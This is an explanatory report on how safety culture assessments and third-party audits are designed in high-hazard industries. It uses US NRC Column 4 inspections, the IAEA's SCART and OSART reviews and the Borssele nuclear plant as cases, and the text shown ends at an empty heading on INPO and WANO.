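# Independent safety culture assessments and third-party audits: design in high-hazard industries and at frontier AI developers

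## Safety culture assessments and audits: terms, methods and design choices

A safety culture assessment is a structured inquiry into how much weight an organisation gives safety when it competes with output, cost or deadlines. Assessors use surveys, interviews, focus groups, observation and documents to judge the values and behaviour that people in the organisation share. The term comes from the nuclear industry, and organisations in offshore oil, rail and aviation have since run their own assessments. In 2026 outside organisations began in earnest to audit frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Those audits raise questions that the older industries have faced for decades: who should be on the team, who should pay, what the team may see, and what happens to the report.

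### Where the term came from

After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel of experts advising the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), reported on the causes. Its 1986 report put most of the blame on the plant's operators, and a revised report in 1992 shifted it to the reactor's design. Both reports named a poor "safety culture" among managers and operators as an underlying factor. The 1986 report introduced the phrase without defining it precisely, but the nuclear industry adopted it.

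The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) later gave a full definition, describing safety culture as "that assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which gives nuclear safety issues, as an overriding priority, the attention their significance warrants. The panel added that good procedures are not enough if people follow them mechanically. It also noted that attitudes are intangible and can only be judged through visible signs, a problem every assessor since has had to work around. The panel expected most readers in the industry to reply "But this is what we do already", so it attached a long list of questions for organisations to ask themselves.

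The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors, has a definition that is easier to work with. Its *Final Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011) defines nuclear safety culture as the "core values and behaviors" that result when leaders and individuals commit together "to emphasize safety over competing goals" to protect people and the environment. The mention of competing goals is useful because nearly every company will say it values safety, but that commitment isn't tested until safety conflicts with another goal, such as when a repair threatens a deadline.

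The NRC's policy statement lists nine traits of a positive safety culture, including leaders' decisions, freedom to raise concerns without retaliation, and a questioning attitude. The NRC cannot enforce these traits because a policy statement does not bind licensees. It also wrote that it would not monitor values and had not developed the traits for inspections. Nevertheless, it built an inspection procedure around the same traits, adding decision making, to assess the safety culture of plants whose performance has declined. It last revised the procedure in April 2025.

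### Assessment, audit and inspection

An audit checks claims, records or practices against a stated standard and ends in a conclusion that others can rely on. A technical inspection examines the equipment itself. Suppose a plant has a safety valve that needs a yearly test. An inspector who takes the valve apart may find it too corroded to open, even though every test record is in order. If the valve works, an auditor may still find from the records that an unqualified technician signed off the last three tests. Neither is likely to learn that the maintenance crew has stopped reporting faults because they believe keeping to schedule matters more.

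In 2018, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) dealt with a nuclear site where workers had repeatedly broken safety rules, the kind of problem an audit finds. *Influencing improvements in safety culture using qualitative research methods* (Shaw, 2021) describes how ONR's inspectors then held focus groups and open-ended interviews. They found that staff shared a belief that management put the programme first and treated safety as important but secondary. Most participants were also actively disengaged from their work. More training on the rules would probably not have changed that belief or the disengagement.

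The IAEA made the same distinction in its *ASCOT Guidelines* (1994), written for small teams that reviewed safety culture at a host country's request. The guidelines acknowledged that even comprehensive checks of equipment, documents and procedures might not reveal how strong a culture was, and told the teams to avoid scores and comparisons between plants. The IAEA's later handbook, *Performing safety culture self-assessments* (2016), goes further and warns that an audit mindset makes staff defensive and reduces the information they share.

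In practice, audits and culture assessments overlap. After talks with the regulator and at the company's headquarters, an ASCOT team began its plant visit by walking around the site to look for leaks, poor lighting and rubbish. The NRC's assessors read overtime records and the log of reported faults, because how quickly a plant fixes known problems is evidence of its priorities. An auditor can point to the clause that a record violates, whereas a culture assessor works from a list of traits with a good deal of discretion. Readers therefore have to trust the assessor's judgement, which makes the make-up of the team more important.

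### Five sources of evidence

Many assessors picture culture as an iceberg, an image that Shaw bases on the work of the psychologist Edgar Schein. Above the water are artefacts: behaviour, signs, procedures, organisation charts. Just below the surface are espoused values, the things people claim to stand for. At the bottom are assumptions that people take for granted and rarely put into words. Assessors want to know about the bottom and can only collect evidence nearer the top. (There is also a more basic objection, that a culture is what an organisation is and not an instrument its managers can adjust.)

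Surveys are the quickest way to hear from a whole site. Everyone can answer anonymously, and managers can compare results across departments and years. In a 2012–13 poll of operators by NOPSEMA, Australia's offshore petroleum safety regulator, 78% of respondents ran such surveys regularly. But NOPSEMA has little faith in them. Its *Human Factors* (2020) gives the example of a typical item, "Safety is just as important as production." A worker who puts safety first and a worker who puts production first can both answer "disagree". Research has found correlations of about 0.3 between survey scores and injury rates, so scores account for roughly 9% of the variation in injury rates. Injury rates are a poor target for prediction in any case, since, as NOPSEMA points out, Longford, Texas City and Macondo all had very low rates before their disasters.

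The best-known failure of a safety culture survey occurred at Snorre Alpha, a Norwegian oil and gas installation. In a 2003 survey, its staff reported rigorous risk assessments, compliance with rules, strong communication and priority for safety. About a year later, gas blew out uncontrolled on the seabed. Nobody was hurt, but the Norwegian regulator ranked the incident among the most serious ever on the country's continental shelf. According to NOPSEMA, investigators found causes in areas that the survey had presented as strengths. In *Assessing safety culture*, Antonsen compared the survey with two investigation reports to test its predictive value.

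One installation is too little evidence to settle the question, and investigators who already know that a well blew out will find weak risk assessments more readily than people who don't. Surveys do sometimes detect real problems. *The Safety Culture of the Regulator* (McBride, 2021) recounts that a 2016 survey at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) traced the agency's main cultural problems to how senior leaders handled pressure from industry. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, and a congressional investigation then found that FAA managers had acted against their own experts' safety recommendations to support Boeing's business interests.

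Researchers usually conclude that a survey needs to be combined with other methods. Rolfsen (2012) reached this conclusion in *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture*, after questionnaires and interviews gave different results in a 2010 assessment of Norway's national rail administration. The NRC does not use surveys in its own assessments and only reviews the ones that plants have run.

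Interviews let an assessor ask for explanations, and they suit subjects that people won't discuss in front of colleagues. A good interviewer asks about incidents instead of opinions, for example by asking whether the person has ever stopped a job and how their supervisor reacted. Interviews are slow (the NRC expects to interview about a tenth of the workforce) and depend heavily on the interviewer's skill. Under the NRC's procedure, assessors may not rely on one person's account until another source supports it.

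Focus groups take less time per person than private interviews and let assessors see how people behave in front of one another and who defers to whom, which private interviews cannot. But in a group, a few people may do most of the talking while the rest drift towards agreement. The NRC advises against focus groups when the topic is sensitive or the work group is in conflict, and its assessors ask any supervisor who turns up among the workers to leave. ONR may limit each group to people of a single grade, in the hope of franker answers.

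Observation lets assessors see how people behave instead of relying on what they say about themselves. The NRC's assessors take checklists into meetings and job briefings and note, for instance, whether anyone challenged the leader's assumptions or raised a concern about going ahead. But people behave differently when a stranger is watching, and may avoid awkward subjects. The IAEA also warns that observers tend to notice what relates to their own speciality and that they generalise from a few occasions.

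Documents show how an organisation intends to behave, and a few also show what it rewards. A policy statement is weak evidence, because the company may have written it to satisfy a regulator or copied it from a competitor. The NRC's assessors ask for more revealing documents, such as staff performance reviews, the basis for managers' bonuses and the minutes of budget meetings. Reading them takes a long time, and even well-kept records can describe a process that nobody follows.

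Assessors compare sources because each is misleading in a different way. The NRC requires at least two methods for every trait and at least two assessors who collect information independently. It calls an insight valid if the methods agree and reliable if the assessors agree. The IAEA wants teams to analyse the results of each method separately, and to describe their findings before comparing them with any norm, so that early impressions do not bias the rest of the analysis. Disagreements between sources are often informative. For example, if written policy lets every worker stop an unsafe job but no interviewee can remember anyone doing so, the team can ask why. Agreement between sources is weaker evidence if management chose the interviewees, the meetings and the files.

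### The design questions

Whether assessors can do any of this properly depends on arrangements that somebody makes before they arrive. Five questions cover most of them.

1. Who sits on the team? In a self-assessment the organisation's own staff do the work, with or without outside help. In a third-party assessment nobody on the team is an employee of the auditee, the organisation under examination. A peer reviewer is a practitioner from another organisation in the same industry. A mixed team combines insiders, peers, workers' representatives or outside specialists.
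2. Who selects and pays them? "Third-party" describes employment and nothing else. A consultancy that the auditee chose, pays and may hire again next year still counts as a third party.
3. What may they see, and whom may they interview in private? These terms make up the team's access. The NRC draws names at random from staff lists and queries any substitute who appears. ONR avoids relying on volunteers and sends targeted invitations, on the reasoning that people who would not come forward often hold the views most worth hearing. The ASCOT teams, by contrast, held their discussions with "nominated staff and managers".
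4. Who may edit or publish the report? Some auditees hold a redaction right, meaning that they may remove specified information before publication. After an ASCOT review the hosts commented on a confidential draft, the team finalised it, and the host country released it.
5. Who must act on the report, and who checks? The IAEA recommends a follow-up within 6 to 18 months. The FAA had its survey result two years before the first 737 MAX crash, so an accurate finding is plainly not sufficient.

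### Knowledge against independence

The first two questions are in tension. Insiders know the work, the people and the shortcuts, and the IAEA observes that they tend to take more responsibility for improvement because they belong to the organisation. The IAEA suggests a self-assessment team of 8 to 12 people from all levels and functions, with at least one culture specialist. But insiders depend on the organisation for pay and promotion, and they share the assumptions they are supposed to uncover. Colleagues in a focus group will think about the facilitator's rank and reputation before they speak. The IAEA therefore advises adding independent assessors for an organisation's first several assessments to reduce bias.

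Outside assessors have no career at stake in the organisation, though they may have a contract with it. But they don't know where to look. A stand-alone ASCOT review lasted one week and involved three experts, who spent about two days of it on the plant itself. A host could mislead such a team without lying, by choosing which people and which shift it met.

Peer reviewers fall somewhere between insiders and outsiders. An experienced operator from another plant can quickly recognise a badly run control room and does not depend on the host for a job. But the operator may be lenient because their own plant could be reviewed next, and they may not see a habit as unusual if the whole industry shares it.

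Mixed teams are an attempt to get both. For a second assessment of the British site in 2020, ONR invited management to nominate an employee to join its inspectors. Shaw credits this with reassuring suspicious staff and making the findings more credible to those who received them. The team found that workers now saw management as more committed to safety, but there was no notable change in how fairly workers thought the organisation treated them. Workers and managers still referred to each other by the colour of their helmets, as "the blue hats" and "the white hats". The evidence for improvement is weaker than it appears, because Shaw is an ONR inspector writing about ONR's method, the second assessment was more rigorous than the first, which makes the two harder to compare, and a pandemic lockdown reduced the size of some focus groups. Having management's nominee on the team may also have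 made some workers more guarded, but there is no way to tell from this case.

McBride describes a nuclear regulator that assessed its own culture using a different division of labour. A project team ran a questionnaire and focus groups, analysed documents and drafted the report. An outside culture expert and an organisational consultant then gave an independent view, prepared the final version and helped present it to senior leaders. The exercise covered about 14% of staff. McBride's suggested improvements include adding interviews and helping people speak openly in the focus groups.

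## US nuclear plants: an outside assessment checked by the regulator

In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a cavity through the steel head of the reactor vessel. At the deepest point, only a thin stainless-steel lining held back the pressurised coolant. *Results of the Safety Culture Program Effectiveness Review* (McKenna, 2023) reports that investigators identified weaknesses in the plant's safety culture as the root cause. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had missed those weaknesses. Its inspectors had guidance on assessing whether staff felt free to raise concerns, but a task force concluded in September 2002 that using the guidance had not exposed the problems at Davis-Besse.

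The plant stayed shut for two years. Its owner, FirstEnergy, hired outside specialists to assess the safety culture before the restart. When the NRC allowed the restart in March 2004, it also ordered FirstEnergy to have independent outside organisations assess safety culture, operations, engineering and the programme for correcting faults every year for five years. FirstEnergy chose and paid the assessors, but it had to tell the NRC in advance who would do each assessment, what qualified them and what they would cover.

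McKenna recounts that later in 2004 the commissioners who head the NRC rejected both a safety culture regulation for other plants and routine inspections of their culture. They also told their staff to rely on inspectors' observations rather than survey plant workers. The system the staff introduced in 2006 works within those limits. The operator of a badly performing plant hires outsiders to assess its culture, and the NRC then checks their work and decides how much of it to repeat.

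### How a plant reaches Column 4

The NRC sorts reactors into the columns of a table called the Action Matrix. It grades each inspection finding by importance for safety, as Green (very low), White (low), Yellow (moderate) or Red (high), and it uses the same colours for performance indicators such as the number of unplanned shutdowns. As a plant's results get worse, it moves to the right in the table and the NRC inspects it more. Inspection Manual Chapter 0305, *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), sets out the rules, and the table below gives the thresholds in force since May 2026.

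| Column | Results that put a plant there | Examination of safety culture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All Green, apart from any White findings that the operator identified itself | Routine inspection only |
| 2 | One or more other White results | NRC checks whether the operator considered culture when it analysed the causes |
| 3 | One Yellow | As in Column 2, and NRC may request an independent assessment |
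| 4 | Two or more Yellow, or one Red | NRC expects a third-party assessment and follows it with its own |

Plants rarely reach Column 4. Between 2006 and the 2023 review, the NRC assessed safety culture under the Column 4 procedure at only five plants: Palo Verde, Browns Ferry, Fort Calhoun, Arkansas Nuclear One and Pilgrim.

The manual distinguishes "independent" from "third-party" assessments. Independent assessors must have no direct authority over the areas they evaluate and must never have been responsible for them. Staff from the operator's headquarters or another of its plants can qualify as independent, but they could not serve on a third-party team. The chapter doesn't define a self-assessment, but managers who assessed their own departments would be neither independent nor third-party. The NRC therefore expects more distance between assessor and plant as performance gets worse.

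The weaker version applies in Column 3. If inspectors conclude that a cultural problem contributed to a plant's failures and the operator did not recognise it, the NRC may ask for an independent assessment. Inspectors follow it up under Inspection Procedure 40100, the NRC's *Independent Safety Culture Assessment Followup* (2025), which takes an estimated 50 to 60 hours. They spend most of that time on what the operator did about the results. They also ask workers what they remember of the assessment, whether they thought it was independent, and what management has told them since. If workers describe a different message from the one in management's slides, that helps inspectors judge how seriously the company took the assessment.

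In Column 4, the operator selects and pays the third party. An employee of the operator may act as the team's liaison but doesn't count as a member. The NRC relies on checking the work afterwards and, where possible, beforehand.

### What the NRC checks

The procedure for Column 4 is Inspection Procedure 95003, the NRC's *Supplemental Inspection Response to Action Matrix Column 4 (Multiple/Repetitive Degraded Cornerstone) Inputs* (2022). Ideally, the NRC's assessors contact the operator and its contractor before the contractor starts work, when it can still change its methods. They request the charter, the questionnaires and interview guides, the team's names and qualifications, and both the interim and final reports, so they can see whether a finding became weaker between drafts. They also interview the people who did the assessment.

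The NRC then judges the assessment against these criteria:

- The team includes no members of the operator's organisation and no "utility operators of the plant".
- The people who designed the assessment and analysed its results have experience of culture and organisational assessments, particularly at nuclear facilities. If the team ran a survey, it needs members who can design, administer and analyse one. It also needs people who know the technical areas and organisational issues under assessment.
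- The assessment covers every functional group, including contractors, and every level of management up to senior executives at corporate headquarters.
- The team collected information on every safety culture trait or justified leaving one out.
- For a survey given in person to groups, with the whole site invited, the target is responses from 80% of the site's population. For a survey sent by mail or electronically, the response rate should typically be between 60% and 70%.
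- The assessment took place no more than twelve months before the NRC's inspection. If it is older, the NRC expects the operator to commission another.
- Nobody outside the team can trace information to a particular person, whether from a report or from conversation with the assessors.
- The NRC disregards comparisons with other sites or industries unless the operator supplies enough detail to verify that they apply, such as sample sizes and how the samples were obtained.

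The assessment must also cover departments that don't work on the reactor. An assessment limited to operations, maintenance, engineering and security would count as incomplete, because human resources, finance and contractors also shape a site's culture. For example, a finance department can delay a repair by refusing to fund it, and the maintenance crew may not know why.

The response rates are guidance, and a site-wide figure can hide a serious gap. Suppose 650 of a plant's 1,000 workers answer an electronic survey. The 65% response rate is within the range, but if only 15 of the 150 night-shift workers answered, their rate was 10%, compared with about 75% for everyone else. The survey then provides very little information about the night shift, when fewer managers are around. The NRC regards results as unlikely to be valid if a survey systematically missed such workers. When response rates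 differ between groups, it expects the contractor to find out why and how the gap affects the results. A high response rate does not guarantee honest answers, as the Snorre Alpha survey showed, so the NRC also wants evidence that the contractor compared the results of its different methods.

A common way for a consultant to make a plant's poor results look acceptable is to report that it scored above the industry average without saying which other plants are in the average, how many people answered there, or whether they were asked the same questions. Under the rule on benchmarks, the NRC considers only the plant's own data until the operator supplies those details.

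Inspectors also read samples of interview notes, survey data and written comments to check that the findings follow from the data and the conclusions from the findings. They review other culture assessments from the past five years and look for an explanation if the results have changed substantially.

### Why inspectors stay out of the interviews

The NRC considers it generally inappropriate for its assessors to observe the contractor's interviews and focus groups. A worker may hesitate to criticise a manager in front of an official who can penalise the plant, and another may exaggerate a grievance for the same reason. In both cases, the regulator's presence would change the results it is there to check. The NRC's assessors therefore review the questions in advance and the notes and summaries afterwards, although reading notes is a poor substitute for listening.

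This does not remove the problem entirely. The contractor has promised that nobody outside the team will be able to identify a speaker, but workers could still be guarded if they learn that the regulator may read the notes. If the NRC's assessors find sensitive information about an individual, they must protect that person's identity as far as possible. They may give the operator only general conclusions about how thorough the assessment was.

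### The graded assessment

After this review, the NRC carries out what it calls a graded safety culture assessment. The more it trusts the contractor's work, the less of that work it repeats. Keefe's undated slides, *Evaluation of Improvement Plans*, describe assessments ranging from limited in focus to full-scope, with a separate plan for each site.

If the NRC finds no weakness in the contractor's methods, conclusions or qualifications, it focuses on how the operator has responded to the results. If the assessment left out a group, or few of its members answered the survey, NRC assessors interview that group, hold focus groups with it or observe its work. If the contractor ran its focus groups badly, the NRC holds its own. If the survey was poor, the NRC checks its results through interviews and observation, because it doesn't run surveys itself. If it has little confidence in the assessment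 as a whole, it considers doing a full assessment of its own, under the two-assessor and two-method rules described earlier.

If the NRC's early results match the contractor's, its assessors can turn to the operator's response. If not, they can widen their review to more departments and traits and use more methods, and the NRC asks the operator to explain each significant inconsistency. An operator that hires a weak contractor can therefore expect more inspection, which gives it a reason to hire a good one.

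Depending on the scope, the NRC estimates that it will spend 120 to 160 hours reviewing the operator's assessment and 80 to 360 hours on its own work, for a total of 200 to 520 hours. The planning budget for the whole Column 4 inspection is 3,000 hours, most of which goes to equipment, procedures, design and security.

Under the 2026 version of Chapter 0305, the NRC can let the operator's assessment satisfy its inspection requirements. It must first validate the contractor's methods, the work itself and the operator's analysis of causes. If it skips its own assessment without this validation, the agency's top staff official must approve the decision as a deviation from the Action Matrix.

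To evaluate the operator's response, inspectors examine what managers told staff about the results, including the talking points for supervisors, and whether the planned remedies match the problem. The NRC accepts that training courses and personnel changes can help, but it wants long-term plans that include a way to measure whether they are working, because cultural change may take several years.

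The procedure also requires NRC inspectors to compare their findings with the agency's earlier ratings of the plant, to determine whether routine oversight should have caught the decline sooner. They put their conclusion in a separate report, which is not public.

### The NRC's own assessors

The inspection team comes mainly from headquarters and from regions other than the plant's own, so most members have no earlier judgements of the plant to defend. It includes specialists who qualify under the NRC's *Safety Culture Assessor Training and Qualification Journal* (2020) as either assessors, who can take part in culture inspections, or senior assessors, who can lead the culture team.

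Candidates study the history of safety culture in the industry (16 hours), assessment methods (18 hours) and earlier Column 4 inspections (18 hours). The reading includes a 2004 inspection report on Davis-Besse. Candidates also take a course on running focus groups (the NRC recommends a two-day external course) and get practice on the job. Finally, a senior assessor and the head of the NRC's safety culture staff interview them. Relevant experience can replace some of the training.

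A senior assessor must have served as a qualified assessor on an inspection of safety culture or of staff's freedom to raise concerns. Candidates study the theory behind the methods, shadow an inspection team leader and appear before a board that includes at least two senior assessors. The NRC generally wants them to have specialised education or experience in safety culture, human factors or organisations, which a social science degree can demonstrate.

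Assessors do not need a reactor inspector's full skills, because they work alongside people who have them. Courses on reactor systems are "extremely desirable" but optional. Assessors study survey methods for only six hours, which is not much for people who may have to judge a contractor's statistics. However, the NRC gives them written guidance on evaluating surveys and can bring in specialists.

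### Pilgrim and Arkansas Nuclear One

Pilgrim, a Massachusetts plant run by Entergy, reached Column 4 in 2015 without any Yellow or Red results. It had two White performance indicators in the category for events that could start an accident, which was enough for Column 3 under the rules at the time. The NRC moved it to Column 4 after the plant failed to deal with them effectively within four quarters.

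Entergy's culture evaluations described multiple conditions that contributed to the failure of both the plant and corporate management to notice and stop the decline. The NRC's team, which reported in 2017, judged the evaluations comprehensive and thought the planned remedies could work if Entergy carried them out properly. McKenna reports that the inspection also found several cultural weaknesses that Entergy had not identified and addressed before the plant entered Column 4. The regulator and the company largely agreed once both had assessed the culture, but by then the plant's performance had deteriorated.

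At Arkansas Nuclear One, another Entergy plant, the NRC's check changed the result. Entergy had identified cultural weaknesses in separate investigations of different failures. After the NRC's team raised concerns, Entergy analysed the weaknesses together and concluded that management had not given safety culture enough explicit attention. This had allowed the weaknesses to persist and had made it harder for the plant's leaders to recognise the overall decline.

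The 2023 review rated this system "highly effective" for plants in Column 4, partly because none of the five plants had returned to Column 3 or 4 after its NRC culture assessment. This is weak evidence, because Fort Calhoun closed in 2016 and Pilgrim in 2019, so neither had long to relapse. Few plants reach Column 4, and those that do also undergo months of work on their equipment and procedures, so nobody can isolate the effect of the culture assessment. The reviewers were also NRC staff rating an NRC programme. Arkansas Nuclear One offers more convincing evidence, because the company did a further analysis there after the regulator was not satisfied with the first.

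### The proposal to look earlier

The same reviewers were much less impressed with the NRC's oversight before a plant reaches Column 4. In every case they examined, the NRC's failure to get operators to act early on cultural weaknesses had contributed to the plant's decline.

The NRC relied on a system of tags for early warning. When inspectors recorded a finding, they usually tagged it with the aspect of culture that had contributed most, such as managers' presence in work areas. The aspects fell into three areas: human performance, finding and fixing problems, and freedom to raise concerns. If enough tags accumulated, the NRC declared a theme, and if the theme persisted, the agency could open a formal "cross-cutting issue" with the operator.

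In data from 2007 to 2021, the tags predicted declines in plant performance. Among Column 1 plants with at least 14 human performance tags in a year, 42% moved to a worse column the following year, compared with 18% of the others. For plants with at least six tags related to finding and fixing problems, the figures were 43% and 17%. However, inspectors tagged about 80% of all minor findings, so the plants with many tags were largely those with many findings, and the data do not show that the tags predicted declines much better than a simple count of findings would.

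The NRC also made poor use of the warnings. At Pilgrim the tags had produced two themes, but the regional office chose not to open a formal issue, as the rules allowed. At another of the five plants, the NRC used every option the programme offered but saw no lasting improvement. In 2015 it raised the thresholds for opening an issue. Minor findings fell by almost 75% over the next five years, mainly because the NRC had changed how it screened them. By the time of the review, no plant had met the new thresholds in human performance or in finding and fixing problems.

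Also in 2015, the NRC raised the threshold for Column 3 from two White results in one category to three. One plant that would have reached Column 3 under the old rule stayed in Column 2, although inspectors had recorded concerns about its culture as early as 2016. The plant received a Yellow result after three White results in four years. The reviewers thought an earlier culture assessment might have prevented some of these problems, which is plausible but can't be tested.

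The reviewers proposed letting the NRC evaluate culture in Column 2 when circumstances warranted it, without requiring the operator to hire a third party. They also proposed training inspectors better and broadening Inspection Procedure 93100, which covers only freedom to raise concerns, to all aspects of safety culture. One version would have added a culture assessment to routine inspections every two or three years, at an estimated 60 to 80 hours each. NRC managers suggested a less time-consuming alternative, discussing culture with operators after the existing quarterly reviews. Some staff disagreed with the reviewers' diagnosis, arguing that the 2015 change was based on a risk analysis and had properly raised the threshold for all interventions, including culture assessments.

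### What changed in 2026

The commissioners have since moved the threshold further in the direction that worried the reviewers. In January 2026, they decided that White results would no longer put a plant in Column 3, however many it has (Safford, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). White findings that an operator identifies itself no longer count towards the plant's column at all. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis, this exemption is meant to give operators an incentive to look for such problems (*Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process*, 2026).

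Under these rules, Pilgrim's two White indicators would have left it in Column 2. The NRC would not have expected a third-party assessment or conducted its own, and the weaknesses its team found might have stayed hidden longer.

The NRC's revised procedure for Column 2, *Supplemental Inspection Response to Action Matrix Column 2 (Regulatory Response) Inputs* (2026), took effect in July. Inspectors who learn that workers are reluctant to raise concerns can now refer the matter for an inspection under Procedure 93100, if the regional administrator approves. This falls well short of the 2023 proposal because it misses weak cultures in which workers raise concerns freely but nobody acts on them.

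The tags have also become coarser, with inspectors now recording only the broad area, such as human performance. Under the October 2024 edition of the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program*, six findings with the same specific aspect were enough for a theme. A theme now requires 20 findings in human performance or 12 in identifying and fixing problems. One commissioner defended the change in a published vote, saying the old tags were subjective and took a lot of effort on issues of low importance. That criticism has some merit, given how little the programme achieved. The commissioners have also told staff to reconsider the thresholds for a theme.

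In the spring the commissioners approved cuts of about 38% in the resources for safety inspections. The team inspection of how plants find and fix problems had produced more findings than any other procedure. Morgan Lewis reports that it will take place every three years instead of every two, with two inspectors instead of four. NRC staff had proposed folding it into smaller annual checks, but the commissioners kept it separate. They also approved new screening criteria that will reduce the number of minor findings recorded, which makes a threshold of 20 even harder to reach.

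Supporters of the cuts can point to good reactor performance. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* puts 90 reactors in the best category for 2025, five in the second and none in the third or fourth (Column 4). But with no plant in Column 4, the NRC's assessors have fewer opportunities to practise.

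## International nuclear reviews: teams of peers from other plants

International reviewers go wherever a host invites them, whereas the NRC expects a third-party culture assessment only at a plant that has performed badly. Since the 1990s, the IAEA has sent teams of nuclear plant staff from other countries and safety culture specialists. The industry also runs its own reviews through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in the United States and the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) worldwide. Their teams consist mainly of working peers, and their reports are confidential.

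### From ASCOT to the Independent Safety Culture Assessment

In 1994 the IAEA offered hosts several options, including the one-week ASCOT review by three experts and the addition of a single culture expert to a longer IAEA mission on another subject. The added expert interviewed executives and regulators and collected what the other reviewers had noticed in their own areas. In 1996 the IAEA dropped the stand-alone review. It kept the option of adding an expert but put most of its effort into seminars and support for plants that wanted to assess themselves "with a minimum of external interference".

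SCART, the programme that replaced ASCOT, gave outsiders a larger role again. The IAEA's *SCART Guidelines* (2008) specified a team leader from the agency's staff, a deputy, and four to six other members. At least two had to be behavioural scientists. The host could propose reviewers from abroad, but nobody from the host country could serve, a stricter rule than the NRC's ban on the operator's own people.

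A SCART mission lasted about two weeks, including two days of training at the plant. The sample schedule for four reviewers has room for nearly 90 interviews. Reviewers interviewed senior managers last so that they could ask them about problems that had come up earlier.

SCART also had a procedure to stop one confident reviewer from swaying the others. Each afternoon the reviewers exchanged facts but not opinions. Each then rated the plant from 1 to 9 on attributes such as whether trust "permeates the organization", and the next morning the leader showed everyone the individual ratings and the median. Suppose five reviewers rated trust at 3, 3, 4, 7 and 8. The median is 4, but the reviewers were expected to explain any gap of four points or more between them. Perhaps the low scorers had interviewed maintenance workers and the high scorers managers. The team left the medians out of its report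 so nobody could use them to rank plants.

The host could comment on the report before the leader finalised it, but the comments were not supposed to change the content of the recommendations. The IAEA then sent the report to the plant and the national regulator, and the host government decided who else could read it. If the host wanted a follow-up, three reviewers returned after 12 to 18 months.

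The IAEA's *OSART Independent Safety Culture Assessment (ISCA) Guidelines* (2016) replaced the SCART guidelines. OSART (Operational Safety Review Team) is the agency's general review of how a plant operates, offered since 1982. The IAEA now also offers the culture assessment separately. A separate assessment usually lasts two to three weeks, with at least two culture experts and a follow-up after 18 to 24 months, according to the IAEA's *ISCA review mission* page. Hosts can still add a short version to an OSART mission or to several other reviews, according to the IAEA's *Leadership management and culture for safety*.

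### What the host contributes

Preparation for an OSART mission takes up to two years. Under the IAEA's *OSART Guidelines* (2022), the operator applies through its national regulator or another government body. IAEA staff then visit to teach the method, and the plant assesses itself against the agency's standards. The plant can present a weakness it finds as a "self-identified issue", with an analysis of the causes and a plan to fix it, and the reviewers decide whether they agree. This gives a plant some reason to look for its own problems. But the self-assessment also influences where reviewers look, so a plant unaware of a weakness may unintentionally direct them elsewhere.

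The team leader and deputy are always IAEA staff. The reviewers need at least ten years' experience in the nuclear field, including five as a supervisor or manager in the area they review. The IAEA excludes people from the host country and anyone with a conflict of interest.

The plant also assigns one employee to the mission full-time as the "host plant peer". This person arranges contacts, attends the team's meetings and tells reviewers when their information is incomplete or wrong. Each reviewer works with a counterpart from the plant who knows the same area.

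A host peer can save visitors from basic mistakes, such as misreading a procedure or criticising a practice that the plant has already abandoned. In a culture assessment, however, the host peer's presence poses a serious risk to confidentiality, which the IAEA described as essential to SCART's interviews. SCART's host peer was a senior employee who attended all the team's meetings, including those where reviewers reported what they had heard in interviews. A senior colleague may be able to recognise a speaker from a single anecdote. To reduce this risk, the host peer could leave the room for that part and check the facts afterwards.

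### Borssele, 2014 to 2017

Borssele is a Dutch nuclear plant run by EPZ. An OSART team reviewed it from 1 to 18 September 2014 at the request of the Dutch regulator. With the regulator's consent, EPZ also asked for a culture assessment, and this was the first mission to combine the two. The IAEA's *Report of the Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) Mission to EPZ* lists 16 team members.

| Employer | Members | Areas they reviewed |
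|---|---|---|
| IAEA | 4 | Leadership of the mission, half of operations, safety culture |
| Companies that run nuclear plants in other countries | 9 | Management, corporate functions, training, the other half of operations, maintenance, technical support, radiation protection, chemistry, severe accidents |
| Slovenian nuclear regulator | 1 | Learning from operating experience |
| Consultancies in Canada and the United States | 2 | Emergency planning, safety culture |

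Monica Haage of the IAEA and Sonia Haber, an American consultant, were responsible for reviewing safety culture. Neither worked for a plant operator. The peers contributed their daily findings, which the two reviewers used alongside documents, interviews, focus groups, observation and a questionnaire for all employees. For example, if a peer reported that workers were ignoring a maintenance rule, the reviewers could ask why supervisors had allowed it.

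The culture reviewers followed the IAEA's rule of describing a culture before judging it, and held three workshops with senior managers to discuss the results. They concluded that staff shared several assumptions they rarely questioned, including "We are safe" and "We have control". Staff tolerated inconsistent work because they believed the plant was safe, and few people challenged that work.

In the survey, 46% of answers about managers' visibility in the field were negative. Workers said they seldom or never saw managers there, even the heads of their own departments. The plant had had four managers since 2010, and staff didn't understand how the changes were supposed to help. They compared the management structure to a boat with one man rowing and seven giving directions. Before introducing one new procedure, EPZ had written a second procedure for what to do when people didn't follow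 the first.

The team made four recommendations on culture, covering communication, learning from experience, organisational change and leadership for safety. An OSART mission cannot enforce its recommendations, and EPZ could legally have ignored them.

EPZ did act on them. The chief executive and chief operating officer both left, and EPZ later made a single plant manager responsible for both operations and nuclear safety. Its new chief executive moved to an office at the plant. After assessing its nine senior managers against new requirements, EPZ replaced four of them. EPZ also reported that when two valves showed defects during the 2016 shutdown, it chose a proper modification over a quick fix, although this kept the plant offline for longer. That decision is better evidence of changed priorities than EPZ's new slogan, "We either work safely or we don't work at all", but it comes from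 the company's own account.

The IAEA returned in December 2016 for the technical issues and in November 2017 for culture. By then it considered 29 of the mission's 30 recommendations and suggestions resolved, including all four on culture. Its evidence for the culture findings came mostly from focus groups, along with EPZ's list of actions and some of its performance figures. EPZ was repeating the culture survey, but the IAEA's report contains no new results to compare with those of 2014. Neither of the original culture reviewers took part in the follow-up, which lasted five days and also covered several other areas. The IAEA counts an issue as resolved when the host has dealt with its causes and checked that they do not return. This test is reasonable for a missing procedure but harder to apply to an assumption that staff did not know they held. The follow-up shows convincingly that EPZ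 reorganised its management and that staff noticed, but it provides much weaker evidence that they had stopped taking safety for granted.

### INPO and WANO

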